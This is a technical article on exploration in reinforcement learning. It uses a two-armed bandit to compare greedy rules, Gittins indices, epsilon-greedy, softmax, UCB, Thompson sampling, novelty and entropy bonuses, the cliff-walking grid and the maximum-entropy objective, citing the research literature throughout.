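# Exploration, risk tolerance and reward in reinforcement learning

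## Why an agent must explore, and where its preferences are set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer. A reinforcement learning program instead receives a score for the action it took, and it can't tell from that score whether another action would have earned more. Engineers use the method to play games, control robots, choose which advertisement to show and, more recently, train language models.

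The program learns mainly about the actions it takes, so it has to spend some of its time on actions that may turn out badly. Its designers decide how much time it spends this way, how much risk to accept, and which actions to forbid. They can make these decisions separately from the reward, but each one affects how much reward the program earns and what it learns about reward.

### The vocabulary

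The *agent* is the program that makes the choices. Suppose a clinic uses one to recommend treatments. The patient's condition is the *state*, the treatment is the *action*, and the *reward* is a number that measures how much the patient improved. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a patient with a fever, it might recommend drug A with 90% probability and drug B with 10%. Today's treatment may affect the patient's condition next week, so the action with the largest immediate reward is not always the best.

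For that reason the usual target is the *return*, the total reward collected over a run. Designers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. *Value* is the expected return from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, when the agent follows a given policy afterwards. *Outcome maximisation* means choosing the policy with the highest expected return and considering nothing else.

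A *bandit* is a decision problem with one state repeated many times. The name comes from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit", and the options are its *arms*. If all the clinic's patients were alike, and no treatment affected the next patient, choosing between two drugs would be a two-armed bandit. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with always taking the best arm:

Regret(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

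where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm the agent pulled in round t. If one drug cures 60 patients in 100 and the other 50, each patient on the weaker drug adds 0.1 to the regret. An agent that finds the best arm and mostly sticks to it has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When regret grows in proportion to the rounds ("linear" regret), the agent goes on losing at a steady rate for ever.

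The *behaviour policy*, which collects the data, can differ from the *target policy*, whose value the agent is learning. For example, the clinic could assign drugs by coin toss for a month and then use the records to estimate how well "always drug A" would do. Learning is *on-policy* when the two policies are the same and *off-policy* when they differ.

*Entropy* measures how random a policy's choices are. Its formula is −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. With two actions and natural logarithms, entropy is highest for a fair coin toss, at 0.69, and a nine-to-one split has 0.33. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a policy π departs from a reference policy ρ, and its formula is Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)). It is 0 when the two policies are the same and 0.37 for the nine-to-one split measured against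 the coin toss. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if π takes an action that ρ never takes.

An agent faces two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the world that remains however much the agent learns, like the next toss of a coin known to be fair. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove, like not knowing whether the coin is fair.

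### Two arms and a trap

The example from here on is a two-armed bandit. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.6 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Anyone who knew these numbers and cared only about expected return would always pull the risky arm and get 0.1 more per pull on average than from the safe arm.

The agent does not know the win probabilities, so it must estimate them. Suppose it starts by treating every win probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a belief with a standard deviation of 0.29. After 60 wins in 100 pulls, the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.05, so most of the epistemic uncertainty has gone. The variance of a single pull is still 0.24, and more pulls will not reduce it.

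A *greedy* agent pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far, choosing the risky arm when the averages tie. The safe arm's average stays at 0.5 from the first pull. If the risky arm's average ever drops below 0.5, the agent switches to the safe arm and never goes back, because the risky arm's average can't change without new pulls.

The probability of this is easy to work out. Count +1 for each win on the risky arm and −1 for each loss. The average is below 0.5 exactly when the count is below zero, so the agent abandons the arm if the count ever reaches −1. Call the probability of that x. With probability 0.4 the first pull loses and the count is already there. With probability 0.6 the first pull wins, and the count then has to fall two steps, from +1 to 0 and from 0 to −1. Each of those falls has probability x again, because the pulls are independent.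 Hence

x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The correct one is 2/3. If x were 1, the count would be certain to eventually fall one step from every starting point, so it would keep falling without limit, but a 60% win rate raises it by 0.2 per pull on average.

The greedy agent therefore abandons the better arm permanently in two runs out of three. This usually happens early. The first pull accounts for 0.4 of the 0.67 probability and the third for another 0.096, and the runs that fail do so after five risky pulls on average. Over 1,000 pulls, the expected regret is about 66, compared with 100 for an agent that only ever pulls the safe arm. The probability of abandonment rises to 0.8 if ties go to the safe arm, but stays at 2/3 if a coin toss settles them, because a toss eventually selects the risky arm.

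Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use nearly the same pair of arms, except that their risky arm gives a reward with probability 3/4. They put the chance of getting stuck at 1/4, which covers only a loss on the first pull. The calculation above also counts later runs of bad luck and, with ties again going to the risky arm, gives 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. They attribute the failure to the agent seeing only the reward of the arm it pulled. If it could see both arms' rewards each round, the risky arm's average would keep updating and settle near 0.6, and the greedy rule would end up choosing the better arm without any exploration.

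A few more pulls at the start do not solve the problem. With ten initial pulls of each arm, the probability that the agent later abandons the risky arm is still 0.41, and it takes about a hundred pulls of each to reduce that to 0.035. The older argument against greedy rules missed most of these failures because it covered only the runs in which every initial sample of the good arm fails. The probability of that falls exponentially with the number of samples, and with ten samples here it is about one in ten thousand. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave what they describe as the first general results on greedy failure, with bounds that essentially remove this exponential dependence. Their motivating example is a review site where each customer buys whatever looks best so far and nobody experiments for the benefit of later customers.

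Greedy rules do not always fail, though. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when they do, for problems in which the agent knows in advance something about how the arms' rewards are related. The answer depends on whether the problem contains what they call a decoy, an alternative set of mean rewards that fits what the agent knows beforehand and in which an inferior arm keeps its true mean reward but is the best arm. In the running example, "safe 0.5, risky 0.4" is a decoy, and an agent that pulls only the safe arm can never distinguish it from the real rewards. If the agent knew beforehand that the two means add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because learning that one arm pays 0.5 would reveal that the other pays 0.6.

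Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds if there is no decoy. With a decoy, the greedy rule has a positive probability of staying on the wrong arm forever, so its expected regret grows linearly. The main theorem assumes a finite set of possible reward functions and normally distributed noise, so it does not strictly cover an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5, and the probability of failure it guarantees may be very small. The 2/3 above comes from the direct calculation. Still, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes from this work that the greedy rule typically has a positive probability of failing in ordinary bandits with several unrelated arms.

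A greedy rule still has practical advantages. Exploration burdens the present user for the benefit of later ones and complicates the engineering, and a platform cannot force its customers to try unfamiliar products. When the situation changes from round to round, as when users arrive with different needs, that variety can provide the information that exploration otherwise would. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule can then succeed, provided the users are diverse enough and the rewards follow a simple enough formula. An agent must therefore explore when it will not otherwise get the information it needs, as in the two-armed example.

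### Where a designer can put a preference

An *exploration preference* makes the agent try actions more or less often than their estimated reward alone would justify. *Risk tolerance* is how much variation in returns, or how bad a lower tail, the agent accepts in exchange for a higher average return. A *policy constraint* limits which policies the agent may use, regardless of the reward they would earn. Designers can build these preferences into the objective (what the agent maximises), the behaviour rule (how it collects data) or the constraints.

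Suppose the designer sets the objective to each arm's mean minus half its variance. The risky arm now scores 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, and the safe arm still scores 0.5. An agent that learns everything about both arms will settle on the safe one and earn 0.5 a pull from then on. More data cannot change this, because the objective penalises the randomness of the arm's rewards, which remains however much the agent learns.

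A preference in the behaviour rule works differently. If the agent chooses an arm by coin toss on one pull in ten and pulls the arm with the higher average on the other nine, it keeps sampling both arms, so both averages approach the truth and the trap no longer holds. Once the averages are right, the coin still sends the agent to the safe arm one time in twenty, which lowers its average reward by 0.005 per pull. The designer can then switch the coin off, and the agent will always pull the risky arm and earn 0.6. Off-policy methods suit this arrangement because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, they learn values for the best policy independently of the behaviour policy the agent follows. The standard example is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

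The loss from a constraint is also permanent. If the designer caps the risky arm at one pull in five, the best policy allowed earns an average of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 per pull. Even with perfect estimates, the agent loses 0.08 per pull for as long as the cap is in force.

A designer can remove a preference from the behaviour rule after learning, but a preference in the objective or in a lasting constraint stays in the final policy. Removing a behaviour rule, however, does not change the data already collected under it. The greedy rule is one example. If a designer removes it after 1,000 pulls, the risky arm's recorded average will be below 0.5 in about two runs out of three, and any policy that relies only on the recorded averages will then choose the safe arm. A ban that applies only during training works much like a behaviour rule in practice, because it restricts the data and is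 then lifted.

The word "exploration" is used both for settings that change how an agent picks actions and for settings that change its objective, and it is not always obvious which kind a setting is. A designer who wants varied behaviour can add randomness to the way the agent picks actions, or add an entropy bonus to the objective. The two agents may look identical during training. Afterwards, the first can stop randomising and lose nothing, while the second keeps pulling the safe arm some of the time because its objective rewards variety.

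It seems right for a designer who dislikes bad outcomes to put that dislike in the objective, and an agent that then picks the safe arm seems to have made no mistake. Murphy discusses the "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal, and notes that its truth depends on what one means by goals. Outcome maximisation is useful here as a fixed standard of comparison, 0.6 against 0.5, whether or not every designer should want it. The question is when exploration preferences, risk tolerances and constraints help maximise outcomes and when they hinder it. Even in the two-armed example a single setting can do both, since tossing a coin on one pull in ten gets the agent out of the trap but then lowers its expected reward by 0.005 a pull until someone switches it off.

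## Choosing how the agent explores

An agent that only maximises expected return will sometimes explore without any setting that makes it do so. Suppose it knows that the safe arm pays 0.5, treats every win probability of the risky arm between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), and has two rounds to play. Two safe pulls earn 1.0. A first pull of the risky arm is also worth 0.5 on average, but the agent can use its result. After a win, the expected win probability rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls the arm again. After a loss it falls to 1/3 and the agent takes the safe 0.5. Wins and losses are equally likely under the prior, so trying the risky arm first is worth

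0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.083.

The extra 0.083 comes from the chance to act on the result. If the agent saves the risky pull for the second round, the total drops back to 1.0 because no rounds are left to use the information.

This plan is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning it is the best one given the agent's beliefs. With a true win probability of 0.6, it earns 1.16 on average, compared with 1.2 for someone who knows the probability and pulls the risky arm twice. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the same gap for a racing car on an unfamiliar track. The Bayes-optimal driver loses time in the first session by braking a few times to find out how slippery the surface is.

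### The exact solution and its cost

In the two-round problem, the agent would stop preferring the risky arm if the safe arm paid 5/9, or about 0.556. With more rounds ahead, a good arm would pay off for longer, so the break-even payment rises. The *Gittins index* of an arm is this break-even payment when the rounds never end and the agent discounts later ones. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it by trying out different payments λ for the safe arm. For an arm with w wins and l losses under a uniform prior, the expected win probability is m = (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), and the advantage of having the arm available is

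V(w, l) = max{0, m − λ + γ[m V(w + 1, l) + (1 − m) V(w, l + 1)]}.

The index is the smallest λ for which V is zero. The program finds it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the range is narrow enough.

*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives an index of 0.87 for an untried arm when γ = 0.99. The arm's expected reward is only 0.5, so the other 0.37 is the value of what the agent may learn. The index falls to 0.70 after one loss, 0.57 after two and 0.47 after three. In the running example, the agent therefore keeps pulling the risky arm if the first two pulls lose, but switches to the safe arm if the third loses too. It never switches back, because an arm's index changes only when the agent pulls that arm.

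Even a Bayes-optimal agent ends up on the worse arm in some runs, because with discounting, further tests would give up more reward than they are expected to gain. For this to happen, losses must at some point outnumber wins by at least three. The probability of that is 0.30, which includes 0.064 for three losses at the start, compared with a failure probability of 0.67 for the greedy agent.

With several unknown arms, it is optimal to pull the one with the highest index. Gittins and Jones published this result in 1974. It greatly reduces computation because each arm's index can be calculated independently of the others. By Villar and colleagues' formulas, planning for three treatments over 100 rounds takes about 1.1 billion steps without the index and 4,851 with it. Edwards calculated the indices of 5,151 arm states in just over four minutes on a workstation, and argues that the method's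 reputation for difficulty is mostly undeserved. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) applies the index to evaluating language models, where every observation has a cost, using a method that needs to store only one threshold per stage.

However, the theorem requires discounting, an endless run, and arms that don't change while the agent isn't pulling them. If the run has a fixed length, the value of information shrinks as the end approaches. For an untried arm, the corresponding index in Villar and colleagues' tables is 0.86 with 80 rounds left, 0.81 with 40 and 0.50 with one. In such a run, pulling the arm with the highest index is only a good approximation to the optimal strategy, and the agent needs a new table for every round. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) reports that such an index takes much more computation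 than simpler rules.

*Bayes-adaptive planning* extends the idea to problems in which actions change the state. The planner treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state and solves the larger problem in the usual way. In the two-round example, the state would be the wins, the losses and the rounds left. A risky pull takes the agent from (0, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1), each with probability one half. This works in principle for any problem, but the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that exact planning is impractical for most problems.

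*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) approximates the solution by simulation. Its planner draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs, simulates a run in it, and repeats this many times, running more simulations of plans that look promising. In a standard maze, it collected an average reward of 965, compared with earlier scores of 818 for the best result listed in the paper and 195 for Q-learning with softmax exploration. More recent work trains a neural network on many sample problems in advance, so that the network can replace the demanding calculation. *VariBASed* (2026) takes this approach, and still describes the exact problem as intractable in most cases of interest.

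Most practitioners use simpler rules that replace the planning with a formula. The exploration preference is a parameter in the formula that somebody has to choose. The rules are easiest to compare at the point where the greedy agent gets stuck, when it has pulled each arm once, the risky arm has lost, and the averages are 0 for the risky arm and 0.5 for the safe one.

### Epsilon-greedy

The agent picks an arm at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average. An agent with ε = 0.1 does escape the trap, but slowly, because while trapped it pulls the risky arm with probability 0.05, or once every 20 rounds on average.

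The drawback is that the random pulls never stop. Once the averages are right, these pulls lose the 0.005 per round worked out earlier (0.1 × ½ × 0.1), however much the agent has learned. The time in the trap adds a one-off loss. The risky arm's average is below 0.5 for ten of its pulls on average, and each of those takes about 20 rounds to come up, so the agent favours the wrong arm for about 200 rounds. Its expected regret over a long run of T rounds is about 18 + 0.005T.

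The usual remedy is to lower ε over time. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses ε = (K ln t/t)^(1/3), where K is the number of arms and t the current round. In the running example, this gives 0.24 after 1,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. Regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3), slower than linear. A faster schedule, min(1, cK/(d²t)), makes regret logarithmic, but *Online Learning* (2018) explains that the designer must know d, a lower limit on the gap between the best arm and the others. With d = 0.1 and c = 5, the agent acts entirely at random for its first 1,000 rounds.

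If ε is too high, the agent's average reward levels off and then jumps when someone switches exploration off. If ε is too low, agents that differ only in their random seed stay on different arms for long periods.

### Softmax

Epsilon-greedy treats a slightly worse arm and a terrible one alike when it explores. *Softmax*, or Boltzmann, exploration gives arms with higher averages a higher probability:

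π(a) = exp(μ̂(a)/τ) / Σ exp(μ̂(b)/τ),

where μ̂(a) is the average reward of arm a so far, and the sum runs over all arms b. The temperature τ carries the exploration preference. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes it nearly greedy.

No single temperature suits the running example. With τ = 0.1, the agent in the trap pulls the risky arm with a probability of only 0.7%. Once it has learned the correct averages of 0.5 and 0.6, it still pulls the safe arm 27% of the time and loses an average of 0.027 in reward per round. Lowering τ to 0.02 reduces that loss to 0.0007, but the chance of a risky pull in the trap falls to about one in 70 billion. The formula uses only the averages, not the number of pulls behind them, so an average from one unlucky pull counts as much as an average from many pulls.

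In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) proved that steadily lowering the temperature does not solve this. Their counterexample uses the same pair of arms, one that always gives ½ and one that wins with probability ½ + Δ. If 1/τ exceeds 2 ln t from the start, the agent can settle on the safe arm permanently, and regret is linear. But 1/τ must eventually grow at least as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ, or the agent keeps pulling the worse arm too often even when it knows both means. A schedule that keeps the temperature high for a long time and then lowers it abruptly achieves logarithmic regret, but the designer has to know the gap Δ and the length of the run in advance.

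They fix this by adding random noise to each arm's average, scaled by 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls of that arm. An arm with few pulls then has a good chance of ranking first. Regret grows at most as K ln²T/Δ, and the method doesn't need to know the gap Δ in advance. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) also fixes the problem, by keeping the original formula and adding stretches of purely random pulls. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) analyses a third option, which keeps the softmax form but adjusts the arms' scores gradually after each reward, and converges on the best arm.

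When the temperature τ is badly set, the scale of the rewards is often the cause. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves τ unchanged, the agent becomes much greedier, even though the problem is the same.

### Upper confidence bounds

*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules add a bonus to each arm's average that depends on how little the agent has tried it. The standard version, UCB1, pulls the arm with the highest

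μ̂(a) + √(2 ln t/n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of pulls of arm a so far. The constant 2 carries the exploration preference.

In the trap, both arms have the same bonus in round 3, so the agent pulls the safe arm, and it does so again in round 4. By round 5 the safe arm has had three pulls and scores 0.5 + 1.04 = 1.54, while the risky arm scores 0 + 1.79 = 1.79, so the agent pulls the risky arm. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus of any neglected arm rises until the agent tries it again.

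The same formula limits the waste. Once the averages are accurate and the risky arm has had a great many pulls, the safe arm can win only if its bonus makes up the gap of 0.1:

√(2 ln t/n) ≥ 0.1, so n ≤ 200 ln t.

UCB1's wasted pulls therefore grow with the logarithm of time, while epsilon-greedy wastes a fixed share of all rounds. The table compares approximate expected regret in the running example. The UCB1 figures assume that the averages are close to the true means.

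| Rounds | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 | at most 23 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 670 | 68 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 6,700 | 520 | 170 |
| 1,000,000 | 67,000 | 5,000 | 250 |

UCB1 overtakes epsilon-greedy only after nearly 20,000 rounds. Before that, its caution about the safe arm costs more than the coin tosses do.

The formal guarantee is weaker still. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) quotes the theorem of Auer and colleagues, who devised UCB1. For two arms, it bounds regret by 8 ln T/Δ plus a small constant, or 80 ln T here. An agent that always pulls the safe arm has a regret of 0.1T, which is below that bound for roughly the first 7,100 rounds. In the worst case over all possible gaps, regret grows no faster than about √(KT ln T).

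Practitioners often shrink the bonus for this reason. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses UCB as a baseline, sets the constant to 1 as a heuristic because it had worked well in earlier experiments. If the constant is too large, the agent keeps alternating between arms long after their averages have settled, and if it is too small, the agent behaves like the greedy agent for most of the run.

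### Thompson sampling

In *Thompson sampling* the agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For an arm that wins or loses, with a uniform prior, the draw is

θ ~ Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses).

The agent thus pulls each arm with the probability it currently assigns to that arm being the best.

If the agent knows that the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5, then after one loss on the risky arm it estimates a 25% chance that the risky arm is better, and pulls it with that probability. After 60 wins in 100 pulls of the risky arm, that chance is about 98%, so the agent pulls the safe arm about 2% of the time. The agent explores less as it gathers evidence, without anyone having to set a schedule.

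The designer sets how much the agent explores through the prior. An agent that starts out confident that the risky arm wins 30% of the time will explore very little. Some versions add an explicit parameter. Villar and colleagues raise each arm's probability of being the best to a power c, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With c = 0.5, the 25% above becomes 37%, and with c = 0 the agent chooses each arm with equal probability.

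William Thompson proposed the method in 1933, but nobody proved good regret bounds for it for almost eighty years. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proved a regret bound of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³ for two arms. The second term does not grow with time, but with a gap Δ of 0.1 it is 1,000 before any constant factor, so the bound is very loose for short runs. For win-or-lose arms, *Thompson Sampling* (2012) showed that the method reaches the Lai–Robbins limit, the slowest regret growth possible for any rule that does well on every problem of this type. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.5, that limit is about 4.9 ln T. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved a worst-case bound of order √(KT ln T), the same as for UCB.

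A sign that a prior is too narrow is that the agent rarely tries an arm despite having little data on it. In large problems the agent usually has to approximate the distribution, and an overconfident approximation has the same effect.

### Count and novelty bonuses

The bandit rules keep a separate record for every option. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, and it may need to make a long series of unrewarded moves before anything good happens. *Count bonuses* address the second problem by adding a payment for rarely visited states or actions to the reward:

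r + β/√N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is how often the agent has taken action a in state s. Because the payment is part of the reward, it feeds into the value of earlier actions, and the agent learns to head for places it has not seen.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the agent prefers to explore, and the running example shows how sensitive the agent's behavior can be to it. Suppose the agent adds a bonus of β/√n to each arm's average, where n is the number of times that arm has been pulled. In the trap with β = 1, the risky arm scores 0 + 1 and the safe arm 0.5 + 1/√n, so the agent returns to the risky arm once the safe arm has had five pulls. With β = 0.4, the risky arm scores 0.4 and the safe arm always scores more than 0.5, so the agent never returns. This bonus lacks the ln t term that makes UCB's bonus grow, so an agent whose β is too small stays as stuck as the greedy one.

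Some count-based methods have guarantees that hold after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. But Guez and colleagues point out that early behaviour depends heavily on the exact bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

When exact counts are useless, programmers estimate novelty in other ways. According to *SENIOR* (2025), count-based methods usually fit a density model, which gives "pseudo-counts" for states similar to earlier ones. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common alternatives. Curiosity methods reward the agent for reaching states it failed to predict. Random network distillation trains one neural network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network, and rewards the agent when the first network's outputs still don't match, which happens mostly on unfamiliar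 inputs.

Prediction error is an unreliable measure of novelty because it includes randomness as well as what the agent has yet to learn. On the risky arm, a bonus based on squared error would never fade, because the variance of 0.24 per pull remains even when the agent's estimate of the win rate is exact. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases the bonus on the agent's beliefs, for this reason among others, so that the agent's objective returns to the original task as those beliefs settle. If an agent keeps finding new states while its task reward stays flat, β is probably too large or the bonus is rewarding noise.

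### Entropy bonuses

An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for being random. The agent maximises

expected reward + α × entropy of the policy,

and α carries the preference. In a bandit, the policy that maximises this sum is exactly the softmax formula with α as the temperature and the true means in place of the averages. With α = 0.1 the best policy pulls the safe arm 27% of the time, and with α = 0.034 it does so 5% of the time, which costs the same 0.005 per round as epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1.

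Regret therefore grows linearly as long as α stays fixed, however much the agent learns. In the trap, the bonus also does no better than softmax, because it doesn't distinguish an arm pulled once from an arm pulled a thousand times.

An entropy bonus needs no counts or model, only the action probabilities that a neural-network policy already produces, and it discourages the policy from becoming certain too early. Tracking the entropy during training helps in setting α. With two actions, entropy that stays near the maximum of 0.69 means that α is too large for the reward to have much effect, and entropy that falls to nearly zero in the first few updates means that α is too small. Some methods instead reward the entropy of the *states* the agent visits, which is closer to a novelty bonus because the agent has to move through the environment to earn it.

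### Which rule to use

| Rule | What the designer must supply | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gittins index, Bayes-adaptive planning | A prior, a horizon or discount, computing time | Few options and expensive trials |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε or a schedule for it | Frequent rewards, and a simple first attempt |
| Softmax | A temperature matched to the scale of rewards | Frequent rewards, when some errors are much worse than others |
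| UCB | The range of the rewards, a count for each option | Long runs with a moderate number of options |
| Thompson sampling | A prior and a way to sample from beliefs | Bandits of most lengths, especially with prior data |
| Count and novelty bonuses | β and a measure of familiarity | Sparse rewards and large state spaces |
| Entropy bonus | α | Neural-network policies with frequent rewards |

Long-run regret rates are a poor guide to short runs. Villar and colleagues simulated a clinical trial with 148 patients and two treatments that worked in 30% and 50% of cases. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 74 successes on average. The Gittins index produced 70.2, the greedy rule 67.8, UCB 66.0, Thompson sampling 64.9 and a fixed coin toss 59.2. The greedy rule did better on average than UCB and Thompson sampling because 148 patients were too few for their extra exploration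 to increase total successes, and because Thompson sampling used a power c of at most 0.5, which kept it close to a coin toss. But the greedy rule's results varied more from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 12 successes, against about 7 for the Gittins index, UCB and Thompson sampling.

In the same simulation, the Gittins index had a drawback that regret does not measure. It gave the trial a 36% chance of demonstrating which treatment was better, compared with 81% for the coin toss, because so few patients received the worse one. A designer who wants to learn how good each option is, as well as earn reward, should explore more than a reward-maximising rule would.

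Random action is close to useless when rewards are sparse. Suppose the agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row before it sees any reward. An agent that chooses by coin toss succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it does, all actions have the same average reward, so softmax and epsilon-greedy have no basis for favoring one over another. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) also says that simple random methods are enough when rewards are frequent, but that harder problems call for methods designed to increase coverage or gain information.

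Large state spaces narrow the choice further, since the agent cannot keep exact counts or exact beliefs. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a long shift from undirected methods, which rely on randomness, to directed ones, which use what the agent has already seen. But the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces exploration with epsilon-greedy, which is undirected, and lists entropy regularisation alongside curiosity, pseudo-counts and information gain as the more advanced options. A reasonable approach is to start with epsilon-greedy or an entropy bonus, and to add a novelty bonus only if the agent is failing to find any reward, because the novelty bonus adds another parameter to tune and can change the policy the agent ends up with.

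## Checking whether the exploration rule changes what is learned

In a bandit, the random pulls of epsilon-greedy lose some reward, but they don't affect which arm the agent ranks first once it has enough data. When actions affect the state, the value of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards, which may include its own exploratory steps. An exploration rule can therefore change which policy the agent ranks best, and the difference can remain after the designer switches exploration off.

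### Cliff walking

The standard textbook example is a grid 4 cells high and 12 cells wide. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move up, down, left or right gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are undiscounted. The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. The agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, so on each move along the edge it has a 2.5% chance of stepping into the cliff.

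Two common learning rules disagree about the best route. Both start from the fact that an action's value is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The agent doesn't know this expectation, so after each move it calculates a target from the reward it received and its current estimate for the next state. It then moves its old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the target. *SARSA*, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, values the next state s′ by the action a′ that the agent actually takes there:

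Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Q-learning values it by the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Take a cell on the edge that is seven moves from the goal, and suppose the agent would act perfectly after its next move. Going right is worth −7, going up or left −9, and going down −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for a new journey. Q-learning values the cell at −7. SARSA's next action is random one time in ten, so on average it values the cell at

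0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−7 − 9 − 9 − 113)/4 = −9.75.

The other cells above the cliff have similar penalties, which add up along the route. The table compares three routes, assuming the agent returns to its route after a random step.

| Route | Return with exploration off | Expected return with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −50 |
| One row higher | −15 | about −21 |
| Along the top row | −17 | about −22 |

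About one attempt in four along the edge ends in a fall. In the textbook experiment, Q-learning learned the edge route, and SARSA learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning found the better policy but collected less reward during training because it kept falling.

SARSA's values are correct for an agent that will keep taking random steps, and Q-learning's are correct for one that will stop taking them. Both methods would account for slips on a slippery floor, because those slips are part of the environment. The choice of method also matters if falls during training do real damage, and the designer may then need to limit what the agent can try.

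If ε falls gradually to zero, both agents end up on the 13-move route. SARSA needs to keep trying every action in every state while its policy becomes greedy, which a schedule such as ε = 1/t can achieve. Q-learning only needs to keep updating every action in every state, with suitably shrinking step sizes. But if SARSA is trained at ε = 0.1 and exploration is then switched off, the agent still takes the longer route, because its learned values still account for falls caused by exploratory moves.

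### What an entropy bonus does to the best policy

An entropy bonus changes the objective itself. In a bandit the objective becomes Σ π(a)μ(a) plus τ times the entropy of π, where μ(a) is the mean reward of arm a and τ is the temperature. A short calculation shows why the softmax formula gives the best policy. Define

π*(a) = exp(μ(a)/τ)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives μ(a) = τ log π*(a) + τ log Z. Substituting this for μ(a) turns the objective into

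τ log Z − τ × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(reward/temperature).

At a temperature of 0.1, this policy pulls the risky arm 73% of the time. Its average reward is 0.573 a round, which is 0.027 less than an agent would get by always pulling the risky arm. Further learning doesn't remove this loss, because the entropy bonus of 0.058 raises the policy's score on the agent's objective to 0.631, compared with 0.6 for always pulling the risky arm.

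This loss can be worth accepting if the rewards may differ from those in training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the entropy objective equals the worst-case reward over a certain set of altered reward functions. In the running example, suppose an adversary sees the policy and then changes the arms' mean rewards. The average over the two arms of exp((old mean − new mean)/0.1) must be at most 1, so a large cut to one arm requires a rise in the other. If the agent always pulls the risky arm, the adversary can cut that arm's mean to 0.531 and raise the mean of the other arm, which the agent never pulls. If the agent follows the 73% policy, the adversary does the most damage by setting both means to 0.562. The entropy policy therefore guarantees a higher average reward, but it earns 0.027 less per round if the rewards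 don't change.

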